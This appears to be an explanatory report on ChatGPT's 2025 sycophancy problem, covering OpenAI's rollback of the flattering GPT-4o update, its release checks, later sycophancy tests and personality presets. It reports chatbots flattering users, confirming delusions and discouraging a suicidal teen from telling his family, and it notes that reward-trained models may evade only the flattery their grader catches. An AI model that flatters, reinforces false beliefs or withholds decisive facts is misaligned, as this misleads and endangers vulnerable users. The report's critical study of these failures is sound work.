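OpenAI had some evidence on this before the April update, from research with the MIT Media Lab that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* adds that a small group of heavy users was significantly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend,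 and that averages across the whole platform may hide what happens to such people. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the finding does not prove that heavy use caused the harm. But a company that treated heavy use as a sign of satisfaction would count some of its worst-off users among its most satisfied.

A better measure would ask people later whether the advice had been good for them, though it would still miss some of the people who matter most. *Who's in Charge?* notes that someone who regrets following a chatbot's guidance may never return to the conversation to say so, and that others may not realize their beliefs have become distorted. Later ratings would also be harder to use in training than a thumbs-up on a single answer. Satisfaction after six months depends on hundreds of answers and everything else in the person's life, so somebody would have to decide which answers to credit.

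### HH, GG and the version OpenAI restored

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a strong reason to doubt that the withdrawn update was the whole problem. They describe the late-March version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, as sycophantic too. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the gains GG had brought in math, science and coding. GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people a day.

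*The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead says that OpenAI went back to gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from November 2024. If that were true, the restored model would have predated all of the 2025 updates, and the criticism of GG would no longer apply. But DeepLearning.AI gives no source for the claim, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's release notes. On 29 April, OpenAI wrote there that it had reverted "the most recent update". The same notes list updates to GPT-4o on 29 January and 27 March 2025, so undoing only the April update would restore the March version.

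The mistake, if it is one, probably came from how OpenAI named the March version. OpenAI gives some versions of its models fixed names that include a date, but it released the March version to developers only as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that always points to the newest version. It said that a dated model would follow in the coming weeks. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard?*, one user thought that this had never happened. Someone looking for the previous GPT-4o in a list of dated models could then easily have taken the November version for it.

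It is harder to establish how sycophantic GG was. OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced responses", but it could be more balanced than HH and still flatter users a lot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no measurement, and OpenAI has published none that compares the two versions. Other evidence supports their report, however. People were complaining about flattery a week before HH, Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, and the trade publication eWeek traced the problem to the 27 March update rather than to April's. OpenAI also acknowledged in its second post that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

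The trouble may have started before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails alerted OpenAI to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". GG came out on 27 March, so an earlier version must have prompted some of these emails, unless nearly all of them arrived in the last few days of the month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries themselves write of "a series of updates" that year which made the chatbot behave more like a friend and confidant.

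This creates a problem for OpenAI's training explanation. If the company added the signal based on ratings only in the April update, that signal cannot have made the March version sycophantic. Either OpenAI had already let user approval shape its models in some other way, as the first post suggests, or there was another cause. The claim that the primary reward signal had been "holding sycophancy in check" also needs qualifying, because the March version was evidently sycophantic anyway. The invented figures in the table show how a signal can limit sycophancy without eliminating it. With two changes, honest answers still score higher, but the model flatters people a third of the time.

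The training explanation may well account for why HH was worse than GG, but not for why GG was already bad. The rollback could undo only the difference between them. Going back further would have taken real improvements away from users, and OpenAI may have judged correctly that most people would be better off with GG than with the January version. But users who read that the company had removed an "overly flattering or agreeable" update had little way of knowing that it had chosen to keep GG's flaws for the sake of those improvements.

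### Reported harms

The distinction between the HH update and the longer period matters most in cases where people were hurt. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and a young mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension.

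The journalists place these cases in the spring and summer of 2025 and do not attribute them to HH, which was available for only a few days. One of the best-known began before anyone outside OpenAI could have used HH. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family his intentions, and in its last messages it gave him practical help. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by November the company faced five lawsuits over deaths.

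The cases also don't show how much of the harm sycophancy caused. Journalists collected them, so they can't be used to estimate how common such crises are, and some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot. OpenAI could not have supplied a reliable count for that spring, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. When it analyzed a sample after August, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. That figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. Altman concluded that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

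Some of the harm probably also involved a fault that has little to do with the April reward signal. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Many of the people in the Times investigation talked to ChatGPT for hours a day, which left time for the safeguards to weaken and for the model to build on whatever it had already agreed to.

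Similar conversations have since turned up with Claude, which never received OpenAI's April update and whose developer, Anthropic, had been testing for sycophancy since 2022. *Who's in Charge?* finds a severe potential for distorting the user's grasp of reality in 0.076% of the December 2025 sample of Claude conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism. In one group of conversations, users described being followed and watched, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as confirmation over dozens of exchanges. In most such groups, the conversations escalated as they went on.

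## Vibe checks, launch decisions and opt-in testing

The April update passed OpenAI's review, although some of the people reviewing it had noticed that something was wrong.

### What each check could stop

OpenAI used scores from its offline evaluations to estimate how useful a model would be to people. These evaluations measure only what their designers thought to include, and OpenAI never said what counted as a good score for "personality".

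The safety evaluations, which could stop a launch, covered malicious users as well as how OpenAI's models answered questions about suicide and health. The health tests seem suited to catching a chatbot that congratulates someone for stopping their medication, but OpenAI has not published the questions. If one was, for example, whether it is safe to stop a drug suddenly, a sycophantic model could answer correctly and still praise a user who said they had already done so.

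OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them more to track progress than to block launches. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. It did not say whether it had red-teamed the April update.

| Check | What it could detect | Could it stop a launch in April 2025? |
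|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Lower scores on fixed prompts, including some for personality | OpenAI named no score that would |
| Safety evaluations | Help for malicious users, bad answers about suicide or health | Yes |
| Vibe checks | Anything an experienced tester noticed and reported | Only by persuading whoever made the decision |
| A/B test | Average changes in ratings, preferences and use | OpenAI named no result that would |

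None of these checks counted sycophantic answers. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a model's tendency to reflect users back at themselves, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a sycophancy test was already in development, and that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, did not already have one.

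OpenAI also used the A/B test to choose among several models, partly by how much users liked them. It first narrowed its many candidates to the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then gave those to some of its users. According to four employees, HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. If candidates are otherwise equally good and people enjoy flattery, the most flattering one will tend to win, even if nothing in training rewarded flattery. The vibe check was the only part of the review that might have countered this.

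### Two accounts of the testers' warning

In its second post, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing because some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some testers did say the model's behavior felt slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team that ran the vibe check, told them the team had said that HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this problem of sycophancy. The testers did not dislike friendly chatbots in general, since the same team had helped turn ChatGPT over the years from a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend.

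Both accounts can be literally true, because OpenAI's sentence is about what testers explicitly flagged during hands-on testing, not what staff discussed on Slack. OpenAI also admitted that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not date the Slack channel, though they describe it before the launch decision. Their article appeared seven months after the rollback, when the problem was widely called sycophancy, so the employees may have used that word for something they had described differently in April.

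The accounts are harder to reconcile on how much the testers had understood. A model that validates people in over-the-top language is sycophantic, whatever a tester calls it. If the team told the decision-makers this much, "slightly off" badly understates the warning. If it said so only in its own channel, people who knew what was wrong had not told those who could act on it. Neither account settles which happened. OpenAI had the records but also a reputation to protect, and a member of the team had some interest in showing that the team had been right. But three employees described the channel, and OpenAI's wording is consistent with its existence, so some staff had probably identified the problem before the launch, even if the formal review had not.

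### Why the numbers won

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the evaluations and A/B results were positive. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as the person overseeing the update, but do not say who made the final decision. Turley had previously worked at Dropbox and Instacart and believed that OpenAI needed to measure how people used its product. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was controversial when OpenAI hired a company to do so in early 2023.

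The decision to launch was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. People who have worked with one version for months may find any new one slightly off, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. But OpenAI was wrong to think that the A/B results resolved the testers' doubts about this one.

Some invented numbers help to explain why they did not. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 updates have a serious behavioral fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 of the faulty updates and 270 of the 900 sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 23% chance of being faulty (80 out of 350).

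The updates then go through an A/B test, which 90% of sound updates pass. If the fault is something users dislike, such as confusing answers, perhaps only 30% of faulty updates pass. Of the updates that worried the testers, 24 faulty ones and 243 sound ones would then pass, so the risk falls to 9%. But if the fault is flattery, faulty updates may pass as often as sound ones, because users enjoy them. In that case, 72 faulty and 243 sound updates pass, and the risk is still 23%.

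A good A/B test result is real evidence against many faults but hardly any against sycophancy. OpenAI came close to saying this when it wrote that it had to be critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing.

Launching also risked more harm than waiting. Taking a week to investigate would have delayed some improvements to ChatGPT, whereas launching exposed hundreds of millions of people to whatever the testers had noticed. OpenAI may have thought a launch would be easy to reverse. The rollback took only about a day, but it began three days after the rollout had finished.

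### What the new rule requires

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, weighing both measurements and testers' impressions. It said its safety review would formally treat behavior issues, such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even if it could not measure the problem precisely and the A/B results looked good.

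In April, testers would have had to show why a popular model should not launch. The new rule requires someone to approve the model's behavior, so an unresolved doubt is a reason to delay the launch. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, how strongly, or what would count as a satisfactory answer to them.

Testers will often disagree. If ten people try a good update and each has a one-in-ten chance of disliking it, the chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, so OpenAI could hardly let every objection stop a launch. A majority vote might not have stopped the April update either, because OpenAI mentions doubts from only "some" of its testers. It would make more sense to ask the uneasy testers what exactly bothers them and then measure it, which the rule permits but does not require. For example, OpenAI could have turned the complaint that HH validated people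 too eagerly into a few hundred prompts containing bad plans and false beliefs, and tested both the old version and the new one on them.

A tester may also dislike a harmless change, such as shorter answers or fewer emoji. "Personality" covers both that dislike and a serious warning, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. OpenAI's position on tone is unclear. Elsewhere in the second post, it listed "changes in tone or style" among the subtle issues that real-world use helps it spot, which implies launching first and learning afterwards. But tone and style had already worried some of the April testers, so a reviewer who relied on that passage could repeat the April decision to launch.

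The rule is least useful against faults that take weeks to appear. A tester can notice within a few days that a model gushes, but not that a lonely person will be talking to it for six hours a day a month later. Testers would have nothing to report, so OpenAI would have no grounds to block the launch. The company could simulate long conversations, release models more gradually or watch for signs of trouble after a launch. The April fault became obvious within two days, so it offers little evidence of how quickly OpenAI would notice one that developed more slowly.

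### Sycophancy scores since the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and it had one in time for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, gives the results. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real conversations and might elicit a bad answer, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, where lower is better. GPT-5's reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, scored 0.040. OpenAI did not define the unit, but if the score is a share of answers, sycophancy fell from 14.5% to 5.2% with the standard model.

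OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o in answers to free users, and 75% less common in answers to paying users. The company called these figures preliminary.

The improvement is large, but OpenAI's training method makes it harder to interpret. The company had graded GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal. Steven Adler's warning applies here, since the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader recognizes. The results from real conversations are better evidence than the fixed test, because nobody chose those conversations to match the training. But OpenAI did not say whether it used the same grader for them. If it did, the grader would have missed the same kinds of flattery that it missed in training.

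It also gave those results only as percentage falls, which don't show how common sycophantic answers still were. A 69% fall would leave a rate of 3.1% if 10% of GPT-4o's answers had been sycophantic, but 0.31% if 1% had been. Across hundreds of millions of users, the higher rate would make sycophancy a common annoyance rather than an occasional one.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not with the withdrawn update, for which it published no score. On OpenAI's own test, the GPT-4o people were still using in the summer of 2025 was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. This fits reports that a good deal of flattery remained after the rollback.

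About a week after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI made its personality warmer. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI said that "Internal tests show no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous GPT-5 personality. The quoted announcement gave no figures, so readers could not judge how small a rise the tests would have detected.

In October 2025, OpenAI created new safety tests, including one for emotional reliance, which means depending on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that could harm the user. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes how the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. Emotional reliance had been one of the research topics that OpenAI's release process left out in April.

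By 2026, OpenAI was publishing more about emotional reliance than about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers the default model released in May, includes no sycophancy score in its safety results. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August, lists no sycophancy test. OpenAI may well still run such tests without publishing the results.

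Both cards report on long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user responds to whatever the model writes, and OpenAI counts how many of the model's answers comply with its policies instead of checking only the last one. These tests can reveal faults that build up during a conversation. In October 2025, Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist whose Stanford lab had helped test GPT-5, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model still could not detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. A simulated conversation also differs from weeks of use, during which the person's life may change.

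The August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for Plus and Pro subscribers, is an example of how OpenAI handles conflicting test results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the model's answers complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the previous model. The share of violations tripled, and OpenAI called the drop in compliance statistically significant. It launched the model anyway, noting that trials with real users had found no increase in undesirable answers. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

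OpenAI had also let good results from real users outweigh a warning in April 2025. This time, however, it checked whether the answers were harmful rather than whether people liked them. It had made the simulated conversations deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better in them than the versions OpenAI had been running before June. OpenAI also disclosed the setback on the day of the release. The main weakness in its reasoning is that bad answers about self-harm are probably rare in ordinary use, so only a large trial could reliably detect an increase, and OpenAI did not say how large its trial was.

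OpenAI had also promised to check more closely whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts that cover every part of the Spec dealing with text, including personality and tone. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant on 84%.

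OpenAI has released this test, so outsiders can run it. But most of its prompts are simple everyday requests, and they cover 225 requirements. That leaves fewer than three prompts for each, too few to track one fault such as sycophancy, for which Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure. They call the test a "low-resolution view" and plan to add longer conversations.

### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI did not say who would approve a model's behavior. It made behavior part of the safety review, which suggests that the safety staff would decide. But the Model Behavior team ran the vibe checks and Turley ran ChatGPT, so the decision might have been theirs instead.

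Within six months, commercial pressure had made the rule harder to apply. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo included the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Anyone who then thought a popular candidate model was too flattering would have had to argue against that goal.

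Two people who might have raised such an objection have since left. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* lists Joanne Jang, the model behavior lead, among the people who left OpenAI in 2026. Her departure alone does not show what happened to her team or who runs the vibe checks now. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July 2026, and OpenAI moved safety work into its research organization that same month. According to The Next Web, OpenAI reasoned that safety staff would take part in decisions about a model from the start instead of checking it just before launch. Critics answered that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay or block a product.

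The April update partly supports both views. The fault began in training, where someone watching for sycophancy might have caught it early. But once HH had won its A/B test, stopping it would have required someone with the authority to overrule those who wanted to launch.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has ever held back a launch over personality, and the safety results for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 don't settle the question. A system card describes a released model, so a rejected candidate might leave no public trace, and OpenAI never promised to announce such cases. Outsiders can test a released model for sycophancy and compare it with the previous one, but they can't see what the testers wrote or why OpenAI approved the launch. OpenAI could publish how many testers objected to each release and how it responded, without revealing much about how it trains its models.

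OpenAI has made behavior tests a condition of use where it considered the danger severe. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. These tests could block even OpenAI's staff from using the model. OpenAI introduced them because of the model's skill at cyberattacks and ability to act on its own, rather than its personality. The seven main points in the card's safety overview do not mention sycophancy. OpenAI also reports a test of emotional reliance for users under 18 and states that its models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with anyone.

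OpenAI also promised to explain known limitations when it announced updates, and it did so in August 2026 when it reported the worse results on self-harm. It has been less forthcoming in its release notes, which are shorter and which ordinary users are probably more likely to read. The 7 October 2026 entry for GPT-6 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* lists new features and rollout dates but no weaknesses in how the model behaves.

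### The opt-in "alpha" phase

OpenAI promised in its first post to let more users test models before release, but in its second it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase only "in some cases" and did not say which cases.

In an A/B test, OpenAI chooses who takes part and learns mostly from their ratings and habits, whereas a volunteer in an alpha phase can explain that the model praised a plan they knew to be bad. Such feedback would probably have helped in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people in the A/B test had liked HH but that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it right away. Vocal users tend to sign up to test new models, so OpenAI might well have heard their complaints before the launch.

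But volunteers differ from other users, so a test with them can miss rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, and 1,000 volunteers have 20 conversations each. OpenAI should expect two such answers in those 20,000 conversations, with an 86% chance that at least one occurs. If the dangerous answers come up when people discuss subjects like their health or their marriages, and the volunteers are mostly programmers who do that a tenth as often as other people, OpenAI should expect only 0.2, and the chance drops to 18%. Somebody also has to recognize the answer as dangerous and report it, which a person who believes that ChatGPT has confirmed their delusion will not do.

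The bias could also be in the opposite direction. People who are deeply attached to ChatGPT might volunteer in large numbers and welcome a model that flatters them more. OpenAI can therefore have good reason to delay a launch if alpha testers complain, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the model is safe.

OpenAI has since collected feedback before some releases, though not in the way it had described. For GPT-5.5, it gathered feedback on real uses of the model from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI built the model for complex work such as coding and research, and partners who test it for such work are unlikely to discover how it responds to someone in distress.

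In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT users try several features early. It offered some Pro subscribers a beta tool that suggests their next message to its coding assistant, and others a way to exchange text messages with an AI agent. OpenAI's notes for late September and October list no opt-in trial of a default personality, though the company may have run one at another time or without announcing it. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in October, OpenAI began giving it to paying users one day and to free users the next. The paying users had not volunteered to test it, and a day left little time to act on anything they reported.

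## Letting users choose a personality

As a further remedy, OpenAI promised in its first post to give users easier ways to shape ChatGPT themselves. They could already save standing requests, called custom instructions, in its settings. The new options would include a choice of several default personalities and real-time feedback "to directly influence their interactions". OpenAI also wanted democratic feedback on the defaults, partly so that they would reflect cultural values around the world. It did not mention a choice of personalities in its second post.

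OpenAI reasoned that one default personality cannot suit everyone, so users should be able to choose. It said they could adjust the default only "to the extent that it is safe and feasible", but did not explain at what point safety would limit their choice.

### Where choice helps

The argument works well for complaints about style. An adult can decide whether they want emoji and exclamation marks, and a company would need a good reason to overrule them. Preferences also depend on culture. A French speaker may expect the formal "vous" from a chatbot at work and find it stiff at home, so either default will seem wrong to some people.

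Letting users choose also makes it less important that the default suit everyone. Suppose 55% of users like chatty answers and 45% like terse ones. A company that gives everyone the style that wins an A/B test will annoy the 45%, but with two presets it can please nearly everyone. This benefit is relevant to OpenAI, which had picked the April update partly because users liked it on average.

Letting users choose a personality helps much less when a model endorses something false. Someone who wants an honest opinion of a business plan and gets praise has no reason to open the settings, because they don't know the answer is wrong. Someone who wants praise may pick the preset that seems most likely to give it. Because people choose the presets they enjoy, those most eager for agreement may get the most of it, even if it harms them.

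In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested ChatGPT on a simulation of such a person. Another language model played a "seeker" drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose delusions or pseudoscience. Research assistants copied messages between the two for 20 turns and graded every reply. The harmful behaviors they counted included sycophancy and reinforcing delusions. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. GPT-5 was still sycophantic, however, and rarely pushed back.

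The researchers ran only 14 conversations for each model in that interface, and their human graders agreed only moderately with each other. But the study compared models rather than presets, and the improvement it found came with a new model, without the seeker having to ask for it. This matters because few people experiencing a delusion would look for a setting that contradicts them.

### What OpenAI shipped

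OpenAI announced selectable personalities with GPT-5 in August 2025, a little over three months after promising them, as Roth reported in *The 6 biggest changes coming to ChatGPT*. In November it added the Professional, Candid and Quirky personalities alongside GPT-5.1. On 19 December it introduced separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each with settings for more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

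For TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer tried the controls over a weekend and found that they changed ChatGPT's answers instantly. It could sound like someone from human resources or an overly dramatic friend. The menu then had seven presets: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical.

By September 2026, OpenAI listed six presets besides Default, having withdrawn Nerdy in March, and the separate controls were still available. OpenAI reported no change to either in its release notes from late September to the end of October, when GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT. It had therefore kept its promise to offer several personalities.

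OpenAI also kept changing the default personality. In January 2026, it updated the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Users who had never opened the personality menu got the new version automatically.

That probably describes most people. OpenAI has given a usage figure for only one preset, Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses according to *Where the goblins came from* (2026). If all seven presets had been as popular as Nerdy, they would have produced 17.5% of responses, leaving more than 80% to the default. The others may have been more popular, but OpenAI called a model's defaults "powerful" in *Collective alignment* (2025), its report on a survey of public opinion. A fault in the default would still reach a very large number of people, even if the alternatives were good.

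### What a preset changes

A preset is partly a system prompt. In the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to enthusiastically promote truth and critical thinking. A prompt written to set a style can therefore include instructions about substance. OpenAI also trained its models for the feature, using a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality.

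That signal had an odd side effect, which OpenAI traced after users and employees noticed that its models kept mentioning goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal tended to score an answer higher if it contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

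During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written with and without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to those written with it. Some of the model's answers then went into later training data, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also mentioned goblins often.

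The goblin episode shows that training one preset can change the answers given to people who never selected it. If a reward for friendliness slightly favored agreement, the agreement could spread to the default in the same way. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but nobody could find this agreement by searching for a word. OpenAI has not reported that this happened, and it does not describe the rewards behind its other presets.

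### Whether honesty stays fixed

Under OpenAI's written rules, a personality preset should not make ChatGPT less honest. OpenAI states on its help page that a personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. The help page statement doesn't mention honesty, but the Model Spec does. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI committed to the principle that personalization in ChatGPT should "never override" anything above the level of a guideline. A preset may therefore change how warm ChatGPT is, because "Be warm" is a guideline, but it may not override the rules against lying and sycophancy, which are one level higher.

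OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that tone can adapt to hints in a conversation, but truthfulness should change only when someone explicitly asks, because defaults like truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

A user who writes "always tell me my ideas are great" in their custom instructions may still get flattery. The firmest limits on what users can choose are the root-level rules, which OpenAI called platform rules until September 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI added one against language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also extended its guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, with examples of acknowledging a person's feelings without reinforcing their false beliefs. These additions partly explain what "safe" meant in the first post. A user's freedom to have their poems overpraised should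 not extend to having a delusion confirmed.

OpenAI's descriptions of its presets are harder to reconcile with a fixed standard of honesty. OpenAI writes that Candid "gives honest feedback" and recommends it for checking plans where "sugarcoating would get in the way", which leaves it unclear whether the other presets are as honest. According to techyes, Joanne Jang said in February 2025 that users should never feel they had to engineer a prompt carefully to stop the model from just agreeing with them. They shouldn't have to choose a particular preset to prevent that either.

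OpenAI describes Friendly as a "conversational sounding board" that brings up trade-offs and likely outcomes, rather than as a flatterer. This description echoes the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. OpenAI's sample answers also mostly agree on substance across personalities. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, Friendly, Professional and Candid all say the user probably is.

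The samples differ more on whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket. Default's answer is "Technically… maybe", whereas Candid's is "not really". These answers are compatible and the question is unimportant, but someone who asked the same kind of question about quitting their job could get different advice depending on the personality they chose.

The examples for the warmth control in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also differ in content. Both answer a request for job interview tips. The warmer one recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team. The cooler one also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. OpenAI promises that answers will stay just as complete when users turn warmth down, but makes no such promise about turning it up. These short examples on a help page are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in practice. Sycophancy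 scores for each preset would be much better evidence, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

### One business plan under two presets

The following example is made up, and neither answer came from ChatGPT. A user wants to quit their job and sell houseplants by subscription. Each monthly box would sell for $30 and cost $26 to fill and ship. The average subscriber would stay for six months and cost $45 in advertising to find. The user writes that the idea is going to be huge and asks whether to hand in their notice.

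The plan makes $4 a box, or $24 per subscriber, but spends $45 to gain each one. It loses $21 on every subscriber, so its losses grow as more people sign up.

| Part of the answer | Friendly | Candid |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I can see why you're excited. People who love plants would enjoy getting one of these." | None |
| The flaw | "Before you hand in your notice, look at one number with me. A subscriber earns you $24 and costs $45 to find, so you'd lose $21 on each." | "You'd lose $21 on every subscriber. You earn $24 and spend $45." |
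| Advice | "I'd keep the job for now and see whether a few dozen people will pay $35." | "Don't quit. Try a $35 price on a few dozen people first." |

The opening can differ completely. The wording of the other two parts can differ too, but both answers should include the $21 loss and the advice to keep the job. At $35 a box, a subscriber who still stayed for six months would earn the user $54, enough to cover the advertising, so both answers can offer some hope without flattery.

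A sycophantic version of the Friendly answer could be entirely true. It could tell the user that every box makes money, that subscriptions take time to grow and that they should keep an eye on their marketing costs, but leave out the loss, which should decide the question. The Model Spec's rule against lying covers this omission, since it forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user understands. Putting the loss at the end of six cheerful paragraphs would be nearly as bad, because the user might not read that far.

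Candid could also fail by being harsh about a good plan. If subscribers stayed for two years, each would bring in $96, and the blunt answer would be that the plan makes financial sense. A user who chooses Candid is asking for directness, and a model that treats this as a request for criticism is still telling the user what they seem to want to hear.

Nothing in the plan supports the user's claim that the idea will be huge, which is also part of the problem. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified in the Model Spec how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance addresses this kind of failure more directly than another preset would, because it is meant to apply whichever preset the user has chosen.

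### Real-time feedback

OpenAI's help pages on personality describe no separate feature for real-time feedback. The closest equivalent is changing a preset or a tone control and seeing the effect in the current conversation. Users can also tell ChatGPT to be blunter or kinder, and OpenAI notes that such instructions can adjust or obscure the chosen personality. People could already give such instructions before April 2025, so the promise of real-time feedback seems to have produced less than the others.

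A fuller version would have carried its own risk, because OpenAI had blamed the April failure on too much attention to short-term feedback, and feedback given during a conversation is very short-term. The houseplant seller might respond to the bad news by asking ChatGPT to stop being so negative. ChatGPT should then soften its tone without changing the $21 figure.

### Public input on the defaults

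OpenAI had already begun some of the work on democratic feedback that it promised. In February 2025, it wrote that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted to consider much broader public input. It published results that August in *Collective alignment*.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

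The 80% agreement figure is less impressive than it sounds if it counts pairs of answers, as one of the study's stated limitations suggests, because random guessing would then agree half the time. The reasoning model was also trained on human preference data, which may have brought its reading of the Spec closer to what people like. All participants had to be able to read English, which is a limitation for a project meant to reflect cultural values around the world.

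Still, this way of collecting opinions has an important advantage over thumbs-up ratings. Participants judged answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected. Because the answers were not about participants' own plans or marriages, they could not flatter them personally. That removes the cause of sycophancy that John Schulman suspected. But participants did not have to weigh their preferences against risks such as emotional reliance, so the study could not show what they would have thought of a comforting answer that did harm over several months.

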